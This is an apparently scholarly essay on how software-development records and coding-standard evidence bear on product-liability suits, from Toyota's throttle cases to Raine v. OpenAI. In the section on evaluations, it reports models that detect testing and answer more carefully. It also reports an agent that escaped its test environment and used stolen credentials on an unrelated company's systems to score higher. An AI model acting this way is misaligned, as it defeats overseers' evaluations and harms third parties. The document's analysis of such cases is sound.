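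DO-178C requires software whose failure could be catastrophic (Level A) to meet 71 objectives, and Level D software to meet 26. Tests at Level C must run every statement in the program at least once, and tests at Level A must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Koopman thinks the Camry's throttle system probably belonged at SIL 3 in the MISRA guidelines, one grade below the top. Bagnara lists the guidelines' requirements for that grade. Developers should write a formal specification of the critical functions, use a restricted subset of a standard programming language, control changes automatically, and test each module to a defined level of coverage. They should also use static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it, and give an argument for the software's safety properties.

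The MISRA-C coding rules, which Toyota had largely not adopted, cover only one item on this list, the restricted language. They forbid constructions that are valid in C but tend to lead to mistakes. Koopman's blog post *Coding Style Guidelines and MISRA C* (2014) recommends that each project choose rules that suit it and follow them with essentially no exceptions. On this view, a developer who breaks its own chosen rules gives more cause for concern than one who departs from published rules it never adopted.

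### What compliance is said to prove

IEC 61508 assigns a failure rate to each grade. For a safety function that operates continuously, SIL 4 means less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Engineers can estimate random hardware fault rates from component data. They have no comparable data for mistakes in software, so they apply the techniques the standard recommends for SIL 4 and treat this as grounds for confidence.

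Butler and Finelli's argument also applies to checking whether the techniques work. To confirm that software developed to SIL 4 fails less than once in 100 million hours, researchers would need the same impractical amount of testing, or very long and reliable records of its use. The claim that the listed practices achieve the target rate therefore rests largely on the judgement of experienced engineers. Their judgement may well be right, but certifying that software complies with the standard does not involve measuring its failure rate.

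Compliance shows only that the developers did what experts believe reduces dangerous mistakes. Barr (2018) warns in *Embedded C Coding Standard* that following his rules does not ensure defect-free software. This is consistent with his criticism of Toyota, because a practice can reduce bugs without eliminating them.

### AI standards and the choice of tests

The main AI standards focus more on how organisations should manage risk than on which tests a model must pass. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to control its AI work. The organisation assesses the risks and likely effects of its systems, then decides which of the 38 controls in an annex apply to it. One control requires it to define and document how it will verify and validate its systems, but the organisation chooses the tests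 and the pass marks. An auditor can certify that the management system meets the standard, but the certificate does not guarantee the behaviour of any particular model.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", organisations should test their systems before release and regularly afterwards, in conditions similar to real use. But they decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

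ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, is more technical. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI component from the hazards of the whole vehicle, set requirements for the training and test data, test the component against these requirements, and monitor it in use. They must also make an argument that the component is safe enough, as in UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles. The specification gives guidance on choosing tests and measures, but developers have to justify their own thresholds.

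The older software standards could be more specific partly because their methods suited code that people had written. Running every statement in a conventional program at least exercises every rule the programmers wrote. But a single short conversation with a chatbot could run every statement in the software behind it and reveal almost nothing about how the chatbot responds to a distressed user.

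So a court could not determine directly from the AI standards whether the company in the chatbot example should have run its self-harm evaluation. A company could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without having planned that test. But the standard calls for organisations to follow their own procedures and document what they do, so an auditor could object if a manager deleted a planned test without recording a reason. The company's release plan would be a more specific benchmark than the standard.

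### Whether broken coding rules predict faults

Coding rules are easier to study than most other development practices because a tool can count the violations. *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards* (Boogerd and Moonen, 2008) examined about 91,000 lines of C software for a small card that let phones and handheld computers receive television. The developers had not used a coding standard, so they had not already removed the violations the researchers wanted to study.

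Boogerd and Moonen ran a MISRA-C checker on 214 versions of the software, then used the project's records to find which lines the developers had later changed or deleted to fix a fault. Fixes had involved about 17% of all the lines in the project's history, so a line picked at random had about a 17% chance of being fault-related. Across all the rules combined, a smaller share of the violations fell on fault-related lines.

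The code broke 72 of the 141 rules. By Boogerd and Moonen's calculation, violations of nine rules pointed to fault-related lines significantly more often than random picks would. That count is generous, because the code broke four of the nine rules only twice each, and in each case one of the two violations was on a line that the developers later fixed. Someone who picked two lines at random would do at least that well about 31% of the time. For 29 rules, none of the violations was on a line involved in a fix.

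Any change to a program can introduce a new fault, including a change that removes a violation. Boogerd and Moonen cite an earlier study by Adams that put the chance at 15%. If that figure held for this project, correcting violations of 61 of the 72 rules would have been more likely to introduce a fault than to remove one. They conclude that following all of MISRA-C might have made the software less reliable. Their method probably understates the value of the rules somewhat, because it counts every violation left at the end of the project as harmless, and some may have marked undiscovered faults.

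Boogerd and Moonen (2009), in *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults*, then studied a larger, more mature television component from the same company. Releases with more violations per line did not have more faults per line. The code broke 88 rules, and one rule accounted for 83% of the violations. Ten of the 88 helped predict where the faults were, but only one of those ten had done so in the first project.

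For 15 rules, violations became more common as faults became rarer. Boogerd and Moonen suggest how this could happen even if violations don't prevent faults. A programmer who fixes a fault may explain the change in a comment whose style MISRA-C forbids, so the fix removes a fault and adds a violation.

Other studies have also failed to find a stable set of useful rules. *Empirical Analysis of Coding Standard Violation Focusing on Its Coverage and Importance* (2018) compared six open-source projects and found that the violations related to bug fixes varied from project to project. Boogerd and Moonen describe a study by Basalaj that ranked 18 projects by warnings from a checking tool and by known faults. The study identified 12 types of warning, out of nearly 900, that were more common in the faultier projects. With that many types, some would probably fit this pattern by chance.

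Basalaj compared whole projects, which is closer to what a court needs. Most of this research is about which lines in a program are faulty, whereas a claimant wants to show that a program with many violations is more dangerous than one with few. Violations could be a poor guide to where the faults are and still be evidence about the team, but these studies give little support to that idea either.

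The results are much less informative about the other practices in the standards. Boogerd and Moonen cite research by Wagner and colleagues in which automated tools found only some of the types of defect that code reviews found. A company that skips reviews may therefore miss faults that no coding checker would catch. They also cite work by Li and colleagues, who credited a sharp decline in memory errors partly to early automated checking. Some practices probably prevent faults, and an expert should have to show that the practice a company neglected is one of them.

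Les Hatton, a software engineer who has criticised MISRA-C for producing too many false alarms, proposed a way to make such evidence more selective. According to ISO/IEC JTC1 SC22 WG23's *Annotations to N0099 made during Meeting 6 OWGV*, he separates rules of style from rules meant to prevent problems, then asks whether breaking a rule has caused a known failure or only could. An expert who counted only violations of rules linked to known failures would show the jury a smaller but more persuasive number.

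AI is also changing what we can infer about a developer from a count of violations. Koide, Mochimaru and Sawai report in *Agentic AI for a Zero-Accident Future* that AI corrected about 80% of the MISRA violations in automotive software in an early trial at Woven by Toyota, a Toyota subsidiary. If correcting violations becomes easy, a low count will be weaker evidence of careful programming, since a company could clean up poor code just before release. Companies will also find a high count harder to excuse. The corrections will themselves need testing, because each could introduce a fault.

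### The ratio of 30 violations to one major bug

Koopman's estimate of the number of bugs in the Camry's software used a ratio of 30 coding-rule violations to one major bug. The ratio comes from a 2004 paper by Kawana and colleagues at Toyota and was based on infotainment software, which runs features such as navigation and audio. Bagnara reproduces the relevant passage. According to the paper's text, ten violations imply one serious bug, but its figure shows 30 violations alongside three minor bugs and one major one. The two would agree if the text read "minor bug" instead of "serious bug."

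Dividing Barr's count of 81,514 violations by 30 gives about 2,700 major bugs, and dividing it by ten gives about 8,200. With NASA's count of 7,134, the 30-to-one ratio gives only about 240. NASA had checked fewer rules, and most of the violations it found concerned macros, which are abbreviations that the computer expands before translating the code. The number of bugs in a program cannot depend on how many rules an investigator checks, but the estimate changes more than tenfold. The ratio could work only if investigators counted violations as Kawana and colleagues did, and the software had a similar relation between violations and bugs.

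The Camry's main chip had about 296,000 lines of code, not counting comments, so 2,700 major bugs would mean about nine in every thousand lines. Barr's team described several kinds of defect in the code, but far fewer than 2,700 major bugs. This is only weak evidence against the estimate, because the team was not trying to list every bug.

The television component in Boogerd and Moonen's second study allows a better check, since it has more in common with infotainment software than an engine controller does. Its releases contained more than 105,000 violations each. At one major bug per 30 violations, each release should have had at least 3,500 major bugs. For most of the project, the developers had between 20 and 40 known faults left to fix, and they dealt with the rest towards the end. Some faults may have gone undetected, but the company tested the software heavily before shipping it, and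 Boogerd and Moonen expected few to remain. The ratio appears to be wrong for this project by a factor of about a hundred.

One of Barr's trial slides cites the Toyota paper under the heading "Violating coding rules causes bugs". The passage that Bagnara reproduces supports predicting bugs from violations, but not the claim that violations cause bugs. A longer program usually has more violations and more bugs simply because it has more code, which is why Boogerd and Moonen compared both per line. Even if the ratio had been accurate, removing 30 violations would not necessarily have removed a major bug.

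The estimate of thousands of major bugs is therefore not credible. The violations do suggest that Toyota was lax about coding discipline, and the software certainly contained some bugs, as Toyota had conceded. Barr's slides quote a Toyota witness, Mr Ishii, who testified that all software has bugs and that the issue was whether a particular bug was important. The number of broken rules does not help much with that question, and evidence about the suspect part of the program is more useful. For example, Koopman notes that the function that calculated the throttle angle was 1,300 lines long and that Toyota had no plan for testing it separately.

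### Formal verification as direct evidence

The National Research Council, which advised the American government on science and engineering, thought that following a good process was not enough. In *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), it recommended that developers state exactly what a system must do, and under what conditions, and then provide more direct evidence that the finished system does it. The council still thought developers needed a disciplined process, because evidence about a program is worthless if, for instance, nobody can show that the version they tested is the version they sold.

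The most direct evidence comes from formal verification, in which engineers state a property of a program mathematically and write a proof that a computer can check. A proof covers every input that satisfies its assumptions, while a test covers only the inputs someone tried, so formal verification avoids the problem that Butler and Finelli described. It used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

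AI systems can now write such proofs for ordinary code, so the proofs take less human work. A proof might show that a single-threaded program, which does one thing at a time, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

Once someone has proved that code has a property, the quality of the development process matters much less for that property. A proof can show that code has no memory errors even if the programmers were careless. In a dispute like Toyota's, an expert could use a proof to rule out a suspected bug, or might discover a real bug when the proof failed. But a proof depends on its assumptions. A proof about the code alone would not rule out a hardware fault that flipped a bit in memory, which was one of the ways Barr thought Task X could die, and a proof about a single-threaded program would not show how the Camry's 24 tasks might interfere with one another.

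This kind of proof does not yet extend to the behaviour of a trained model. Engineers can define a memory error precisely, but nobody has a mathematical definition of a reply that encourages self-harm, so they have no clear statement to prove. They could verify the ordinary code that runs a chatbot, but this would show only that the computer carries out the model's calculations correctly, and correct calculations can still produce a harmful reply.

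Researchers can prove some narrow properties of small neural networks, for example that slight changes to a particular image will not alter how the network classifies it. The methods require a great deal of computation as networks grow, and these properties are far simpler than the ones at issue in a lawsuit over a chatbot's advice. For now, the best direct evidence of how a chatbot behaves usually comes from tests, including the kind of evaluation the company in the example skipped.

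## AI development records as evidence, and the first lawsuits that use them

Besides test results, AI developers produce records of what data a model learned from, who approved its release and what staff thought of it at the time. People suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have begun to build cases on such records, or on press reports of them. In the best-known suit, *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a teenager who died allege that the company squeezed months of safety testing into one week. As of early December 2026, no reported ruling had decided whether this was true or whether it contributed to his death.

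### What each record can show

Hilbert describes an AI system as the result of deliberate choices at several layers: the developers' goal, the training, the instructions and safeguards they add for release, the user's prompts, and the oversight afterwards. Developers record many of these choices. For example, software saves settings and measurements in a training log while a model learns, and developers publish a system card that describes the model's tests and known risks.

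| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open | Why it might be missing, besides carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data records | Where the data came from and what the developer filtered out | Whether anything in the data led to a particular reply | Another company supplied the data, or privacy rules required deletion |
| Training logs | The settings used and which version came out of each run | Why the model answers as it does | Logs are bulky, and engineers delete old ones routinely |
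| Behaviour rules | How the developer wanted the model to act, and when that changed | Whether the model obeyed | A small team may have agreed the rules informally |
| Evaluation plans | Which risks staff foresaw before release | Whether the planned tests were any good | Staff may have tested without a written plan |
| Evaluation results | How one version did on particular tests | How it behaves in situations nobody tested | The developer may have relied on results for a similar model |
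| System cards | What the developer told the public | What it chose to leave out | Minor updates may not get a new card |
| Release approvals | Who decided, and which warnings they had seen | Whether more information would have changed the decision | The decision may have been made in a meeting without minutes |
| Incident reports | What the developer knew about earlier harm, and when | How common the harm is, since many users never complain | Nobody may have reported anything |
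| Staff messages | What individual employees believed or feared | Whether they were right | Messages may expire automatically, or staff may have talked in person |

A missing record is more significant when the company normally keeps one. If the company in the chatbot example had filed evaluation results for its last five models but none for this one, a court would have good reason to ask why. A start-up that had never filed any could more easily blame inexperience. Courts can sometimes hold a missing record against the company that should have kept it, but they still have to consider why it is missing.

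Staff messages can be the most persuasive records and the easiest to overrate, because in a large company somebody will probably have objected to almost any launch. An engineer's note that "we are rushing this" is some evidence of general carelessness. If the engineer instead wrote that the chatbot starts to encourage self-harm after fifty messages, that would be evidence that the company knew about the flaw in question.

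System cards are weak evidence in one respect, because the company writes them for the public and largely decides what they include, although some statutes now require large developers to publish their safety frameworks. A card can still commit the company to an account that its internal records later contradict.

### Why a passed evaluation may prove little

If a model fails an evaluation and the company releases it unchanged, the results are strong evidence of breach, because they show the company knew of the problem. A pass is much weaker evidence of care, because it shows only how the model did in the situations the testers chose, and testers can cover only a few.

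Hilbert estimates that there are about 10^640,000 possible GPT-4 prompts (a prompt can hold 128,000 tokens, and each can be any of about 100,000). No set of tests can cover a meaningful fraction of these. Testing a sample can still be useful, but test conversations often differ from real ones in ways that affect safety.

GPT-4o, the version of ChatGPT at issue in *Raine*, seems to have had this problem. The *First Amended Complaint*, by the parents' law firm, Edelson PC, cites test results from the system card that OpenAI published for a later model, GPT-5, in August 2025. In the category for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% when testers asked a single harmful question, but 73.5% in conversations with several rounds of messages. The longer tests may also have been harder in other ways, so length may not explain the whole difference. But OpenAI wrote that month that its safeguards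 could become less reliable in long conversations.

The parents infer that OpenAI tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions before releasing it in May 2024. This is plausible, but their source is the system card for another model, published 15 months later, which is indirect evidence of how OpenAI tested GPT-4o. The original evaluation plan and results would be much better evidence.

OpenAI could also argue that testing with single questions was normal practice in 2024, much as Toyota objected in Bookout to a standard published after it had built the car. The argument would be less convincing if OpenAI had designed GPT-4o to encourage long conversations, as the parents allege, because the company would have had its own reason to test such conversations.

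Another difficulty is that recent models often detect when they are being tested. The messages in a self-harm evaluation may be tidier than those of a real person in distress, and a model that detects this may answer more carefully than it would in ordinary use. Its score would then overstate its safety, even if nobody at the company had cheated. A developer that knows its model does this has reason to doubt a pass, so the pass is weaker evidence that the developer took reasonable care.

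A model may also pursue a high score in ways its developers did not intend. Hilbert describes a cybersecurity agent, an AI system that takes actions by itself, whose developers had turned off some of its safeguards to measure its raw ability. In an attempt to score higher, it escaped from its test environment and used stolen credentials to enter an unrelated company's systems. The record of this episode contains about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The Camry's engine computer kept no comparable record of its own failures. But a log of an agent's actions does not identify what in its training led to them.

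### *Raine v. OpenAI*: the allegations about testing

Adam Raine was 16 when he killed himself in April 2025, after months of talking to ChatGPT about suicide. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August, alleging both strict product liability and negligence.

According to Edelson PC, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but Altman moved the launch to 13 May after learning that Google would present a new model on 14 May. The company compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. When safety staff asked for more time for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, Altman personally overruled them. One employee said that colleagues had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe, and that "We basically failed at the process."

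These are allegations, and the complaint attributes the one-week figure to "reports". Two June 2026 complaints from other families, Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), repeat the figure and the remark about the party, but repetition adds no evidence. The families will need testimony from the people involved, or the evaluation plan as it stood before and after Altman changed the date.

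The plaintiffs will also need to show which tests OpenAI cut. The complaint says that members of OpenAI's preparedness team called the process "squeezed", but it describes that team as evaluating catastrophic risks. More time to check whether GPT-4o could help someone build a weapon would probably not have revealed how it talked to a suicidal teenager. If OpenAI cut tests of long conversations about self-harm, the allegation would be far more relevant to Adam's death.

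### What the parents offer on causation

In one fairly specific argument, the complaint links the rushed launch to the death through the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. The parents say OpenAI had too little time to find conflicts between the rules. One rule required ChatGPT to refuse requests for help with self-harm, while others required it to assume users meant well and not to ask them to clarify their intent. As a result, the parents argue, ChatGPT treated each new message as innocent despite everything Adam had already told it.

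This is closer to mechanism evidence than anything in the allegations about the week of testing, but it has two weak points. The transcript of Adam's last night shows ChatGPT telling him that it knew what he was asking, which is hard to reconcile with a failure to recognise his intent. The parents also argue that OpenAI deliberately loosened its rules to keep users engaged. If the company wanted the rules it wrote, it might have kept them even with more time. A complaint can include alternative theories like these, but a jury would need a reason to believe at least one of them.

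OpenAI's deliberate change to its rules is the more important part of the parents' case. From 2022, its guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. Five days before the launch of GPT-4o, the company replaced them with a Model Spec under which ChatGPT should offer support and crisis resources but "not change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, it removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. The parents say that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and that messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold.

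The timing fits their theory, but his condition was also getting worse, which might have led him to write more under any rules. The rules also still said that ChatGPT must not encourage self-harm. If it broke that rule, the Model Spec does not fully explain its replies, and what went wrong inside the model would still need to be explained.

The parents have stronger evidence that OpenAI could have intervened. According to Edelson PC, OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but nothing stopped the conversations. ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted text, so OpenAI had a way to make it refuse. This evidence concerns Adam himself and the months when he used ChatGPT, whereas the compressed testing took place almost a year before he died.

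The same software is another example of why test scores can mislead. OpenAI's documentation lists its accuracy on self-harm content as up to 99.8%, but the parents say it gave a risk score of 0% to a photograph from Adam's last night that showed his preparations.

Comparing safeguards in this way resembles a method that *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes for courts. Courts would treat the safeguards built into an AI system, called its safety architecture, as a proxy for the care its makers took. They could use this method even if the development records had disappeared. It is less useful for deciding whether a company tested properly, because a company can build in good safeguards without checking that they work.

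Under California law, a defect or breach must have been a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, and it generally does not qualify if the same harm would have happened anyway. The parents point to the encouragement and practical information that ChatGPT gave Adam, and to its failure to end the conversations. They add that proper warnings would have let them monitor or prevent his use of it. They do not specify what longer testing would have found, or what OpenAI would have done about it. They even suggest that OpenAI may have discovered the model's weakness in long conversations during the short tests and released it anyway. That would strengthen the case for breach, but it would also mean that OpenAI did not need the missing weeks to find the problem.

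The compressed testing may therefore matter most to the size of the award. To support their claim for punitive damages, the parents allege "conscious disregard" for the safety of minors. Evidence that Altman overruled his own safety staff would support such a claim, as evidence of Toyota's poor practice may have done in *Bookout*. Hilbert reports that jurors in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a case about the design of social media, found that Meta and Google had acted with malice, oppression or fraud.

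### OpenAI's answer and the rulings so far

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. The company argued that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause the death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had shown several risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for years before using it. Booth (2025), in *USA*, reports that OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of the product. The parents' lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

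This defence would work even if everything the parents say about the testing were true. It puts them in the position of Ms Jones, the Lipitor user with other risk factors for diabetes, because their own complaint quotes Adam telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. Unlike Ms Jones, they have a transcript of the alleged cause, ChatGPT, responding to his plans in detail. This makes it easier to argue that ChatGPT contributed to his death happening when and how it did, even if he was already at risk.

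The court has so far dealt with procedure. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), which Judge Stephen Murphy signed on 3 February, grouped *Raine* with 11 other suits so that one judge could manage them together. OpenAI supported the grouping and Adam's father opposed it. Murphy also paused all 12 cases until a judge took over the group, so nobody could continue a challenge to the complaints or file a motion to force disclosure of documents before then.

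The group has kept growing. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers told the new judge at a July hearing to expect at least 50 suits, up from about two dozen. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026) counted 33 on 1 December.

### Other injury suits

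The earlier case against Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters, went further on the law. A mother sued in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Hilbert quotes narrower wording, in which the judge was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech "at this stage". This was also the decision that treated an entire chatbot as a product.

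The ruling did not address whether Character.AI had tested its product properly. But rulings of this kind affect whether evidence about a company's development process comes out, because a claimant whose case ends at this stage will usually not see the company's internal records.

In *Lyons v. OpenAI*, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT's design and a failure to warn contributed to his suicide. A separate state case concerns his mother's death. In April 2026 a federal judge, without ruling on fault, refused to halt the estate's suit in favour of the state case because he doubted that that case would resolve every issue (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

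Causation is even harder to prove when a user attacks strangers. A woman is suing OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which she says ChatGPT encouraged. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company has asked the court to dismiss her claim, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Even good evidence of poor testing would not show that OpenAI had a duty to warn.

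### The state attorneys general

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight October complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. The complaints mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe without good grounds when they were harmful. They also accuse the company of rushing from one release to the next with too little safety testing, and cite warnings from whistleblowers.

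Process evidence fits this deception charge better than it fits the parents' claim in *Raine*. If a company tells the public that it tests its models thoroughly, a record of cancelled tests bears directly on whether it told the truth. States can usually bring deception claims without proving that the false statement injured a particular person, so they may not need to prove specific causation. They still need some evidence of general causation to show that the product was harmful, and they offer examples in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, or assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence.

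Iowa has added a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. The states cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent that can act on real computers may do damage during a test, so this count is about how OpenAI ran its tests rather than about tests it left out.

Bernard and Hendrix note that many of the allegations resemble claims that Meta settled with state attorneys general in August 2026. The settlement may have encouraged the new suits, but it did not establish that such claims would succeed at trial.

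### How mock jurors assign blame

If one of these cases reaches a jury, ordinary people will have to divide the fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people might do this by asking 199 Americans recruited online to each judge two of four invented accidents involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot be legally at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

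About 36% of the participants put some blame on the AI system in at least one of their two cases. When they could no longer blame the AI, they often moved part of its share to someone other than the company. Three participants had started with the same division for the leaked manuscript: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One of them moved the AI's whole share to the company, for a total of 55%. Another raised the other three shares roughly in proportion. The third cut the company's share to 30%, and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%.

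In 71 of the 97 answers in which people had blamed the AI (73%), they shifted some of its share to the victim or the user. This figure assumes that the company should have absorbed the AI's whole share, so it includes people who scaled up every other share. After allowing for scaling, a shift remained in 26 of 95 answers (27%), or about 7% of all valid answers in the study. The effect is real but fairly uncommon, and the result adjusted for scaling is the better guide to whether jurors treat companies leniently.

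In the last stage, participants learned how the law would convert their fault percentages into damages. Some learned rules with a sharp threshold, such as one that gives nothing to a victim who is at least 50% at fault. Only 10 of 258 answers under such rules (3.9%) crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) among participants who had not learned about the threshold.

Nguyen and colleagues did not test the effect of a skipped evaluation or a rushed launch, so their study cannot show how much weight jurors would give to process evidence. But two of the people who crossed a threshold explained themselves by criticising how the company had built the AI. One said the company could have trained the system to ask about existing medical conditions, and the other blamed missing guardrails. The second had failed the study's attention check, and two people are far too few to establish a pattern.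 It would be worth testing whether jurors who already want to blame a company use its development practices to justify doing so.

The weight-loss case most closely resembles OpenAI's defence in *Raine* because the AI had recommended seeing a doctor. One participant blamed the victim for ignoring this advice. On average, participants put 64.3% of the fault on the victim, although the researchers had written the facts to suggest about 50%. In a state that reduces damages by the victim's share of fault, a victim with a loss of $100,000 would receive about $36,000. Jurors might reason similarly about OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT told Adam more than 100 times to seek help, though they may expect less of a 16-year-old in a crisis than of an adult on a diet.

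## How much poor practice says about the cause of a particular harm

Jurors who believe everything a claimant says about a company's poor practice still have to decide how likely it is that the product caused the harm. Few would use a formula, but writing out the calculation helps show how much process evidence can prove and which facts the answer depends on.

### Weighing two explanations of a crash

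Consider a crash like Bookout's, and assume that only two explanations are possible: the software failed, or the driver pressed the wrong pedal. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives a version that uses odds:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds compare the two explanations before anyone considers the evidence, and the posterior odds compare them afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding the evidence if the software failed, divided by the probability of finding it if the driver made a mistake.

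The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose driver error causes nine times as many of these crashes as software failure, so the prior odds of software failure are 1 to 9. Investigators are twice as likely to find poor development practice if the software failed as if the driver made an error. They are six times as likely to find physical traces, such as overheated brakes, which suggest that the driver was pressing the brake pedal.

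| Evidence considered | Odds of software failure to driver error | Probability of software failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Process evidence only | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| Physical traces only | 6 to 9 | 40% |
| Both | 12 to 9 | 57% |

The claimant needs both kinds of evidence to get past 50%. The traces matter more, but a court would change the result if it excluded the process evidence because it could not prove the cause by itself. American rules of evidence don't require each piece of evidence to do that. Evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to change the probability of a fact that matters to the case, and many theorists interpret this as a likelihood ratio other than one.

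The result also depends heavily on the prior odds. If software failure caused 5% of these crashes instead of 10%, the same evidence would make it only 39% likely that software failure caused this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this kind of uncertainty with *State v. Boyd*, a paternity case in which the genetic evidence had a likelihood ratio of 1,121. Even someone who initially thought it only 1% likely that the man was the father should have ended up thinking it about 92% likely. Process evidence will probably never be that strong, so people who disagree about how often software fails will often disagree about the verdict.

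Lawyers can easily make the likelihood ratio seem larger than it is by showing that a lapse is rare. Suppose only 3% of children who have not been abused rock back and forth, and 3% of abused children do too. Rocking is then rare, but it is no evidence of abuse. Similarly, a claimant who shows that only 3% of carmakers skip code reviews would still need to show that skipped reviews are more common among cars whose software failed.

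### When the evidence overlaps

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the process evidence and the traces are independent once we know what caused the crash. Among crashes caused by software, the traces must be equally common whether or not the company's practice was poor, and the same must be true among crashes caused by drivers.

The two findings could easily be dependent. An investigator who has read about the company's careless programming may be quicker to interpret an ambiguous mark as a sign of braking. If the traces multiplied the odds by only four after allowing for this, the probability would fall to 47%, and the claimant would lose. Dependence can also help the claimant. If the company skipped its review of the one function whose failure would leave these traces, the two findings together could multiply the odds by more than 12.

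Overlap is a bigger danger within the process evidence. If one hurried manager was responsible for four lapses, together they may be little more evidence of software failure than one would be. An expert who treated each lapse as doubling the odds would nevertheless raise the probability of software failure from 10% to 64%, without any physical evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two security cameras pointed at the same spot. If someone who merely looks like the defendant walks past, both will probably record the resemblance, so the second recording adds little.

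A mistake of this kind contributed to the conviction of Sally Clark, a British mother whose two baby sons died suddenly. A paediatrician put the chance of one such natural death in a family like hers at 1 in 8,543, then multiplied the figure by itself to get 1 in 73 million for two. This ignored the possibility that something genetic or environmental had put both children at risk. An appeal court eventually overturned the conviction.

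The odds can also be converted to a probability only if one of the two explanations must be true. Suppose a sticking pedal is a third possibility, twice as common as software failure. It would leave the same traces as a software failure but has no connection with poor programming. Software failure would still lead driver error 12 to 9, but the sticking pedal would have a weight of 12 too, and the probability of software failure would drop from 57% to 36%. This is why it mattered that inspectors found no mechanical problem in Bookout's car.

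### What an empty log proves

Suppose the company points out that the car's computer has no record of a software failure. If the computer never records such failures, the log will be empty whether the software failed or the driver made a mistake. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability stays at 57%. Judge Selna likewise called the lack of a record in *St. John* inconclusive.

An empty log helps the company only to the extent that a failure would have left an entry. If the computer recorded 90% of software failures and never recorded a false one, the likelihood ratio would be 0.1, and the probability of software failure would fall from 57% to about 12%. If it recorded only half, the probability would fall to 40%. A company that relies on an empty log should therefore have to show how reliably the log records that type of failure, for example by deliberately causing one and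 checking for an entry.

### The probability of causation

Well-made software also fails sometimes, so proving that the software failed does not prove that poor practice was to blame. A claimant in negligence needs to know the probability of causation, meaning the chance that the harm would not have happened without the conduct she complains of. Experts often calculate it with a formula from epidemiology, the study of disease in populations:

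probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

RR, the relative risk, is the failure rate under poor practice divided by the rate under good practice. The formula gives the proportion of failures under poor practice that are in excess of the number expected under good practice.

The Texas Supreme Court explained the reasoning in *Merrell Dow v. Havner* (1997), a drug case discussed in Sridharan's *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* (2025). If six in every 1,000 people develop a condition without taking a drug, and nine in 1,000 develop it when they take it, the relative risk is 1.5. Only three of the nine cases are extra, so the drug probably did not cause any given case. If 12 in 1,000 people who take the drug develop the condition, the relative risk is 2 and the probability that the drug caused a given case is 50%. If 15 do, the relative risk is 2.5, nine of the 15 cases are extra,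 and the probability is 60%. "More likely than not" therefore requires a relative risk above 2.

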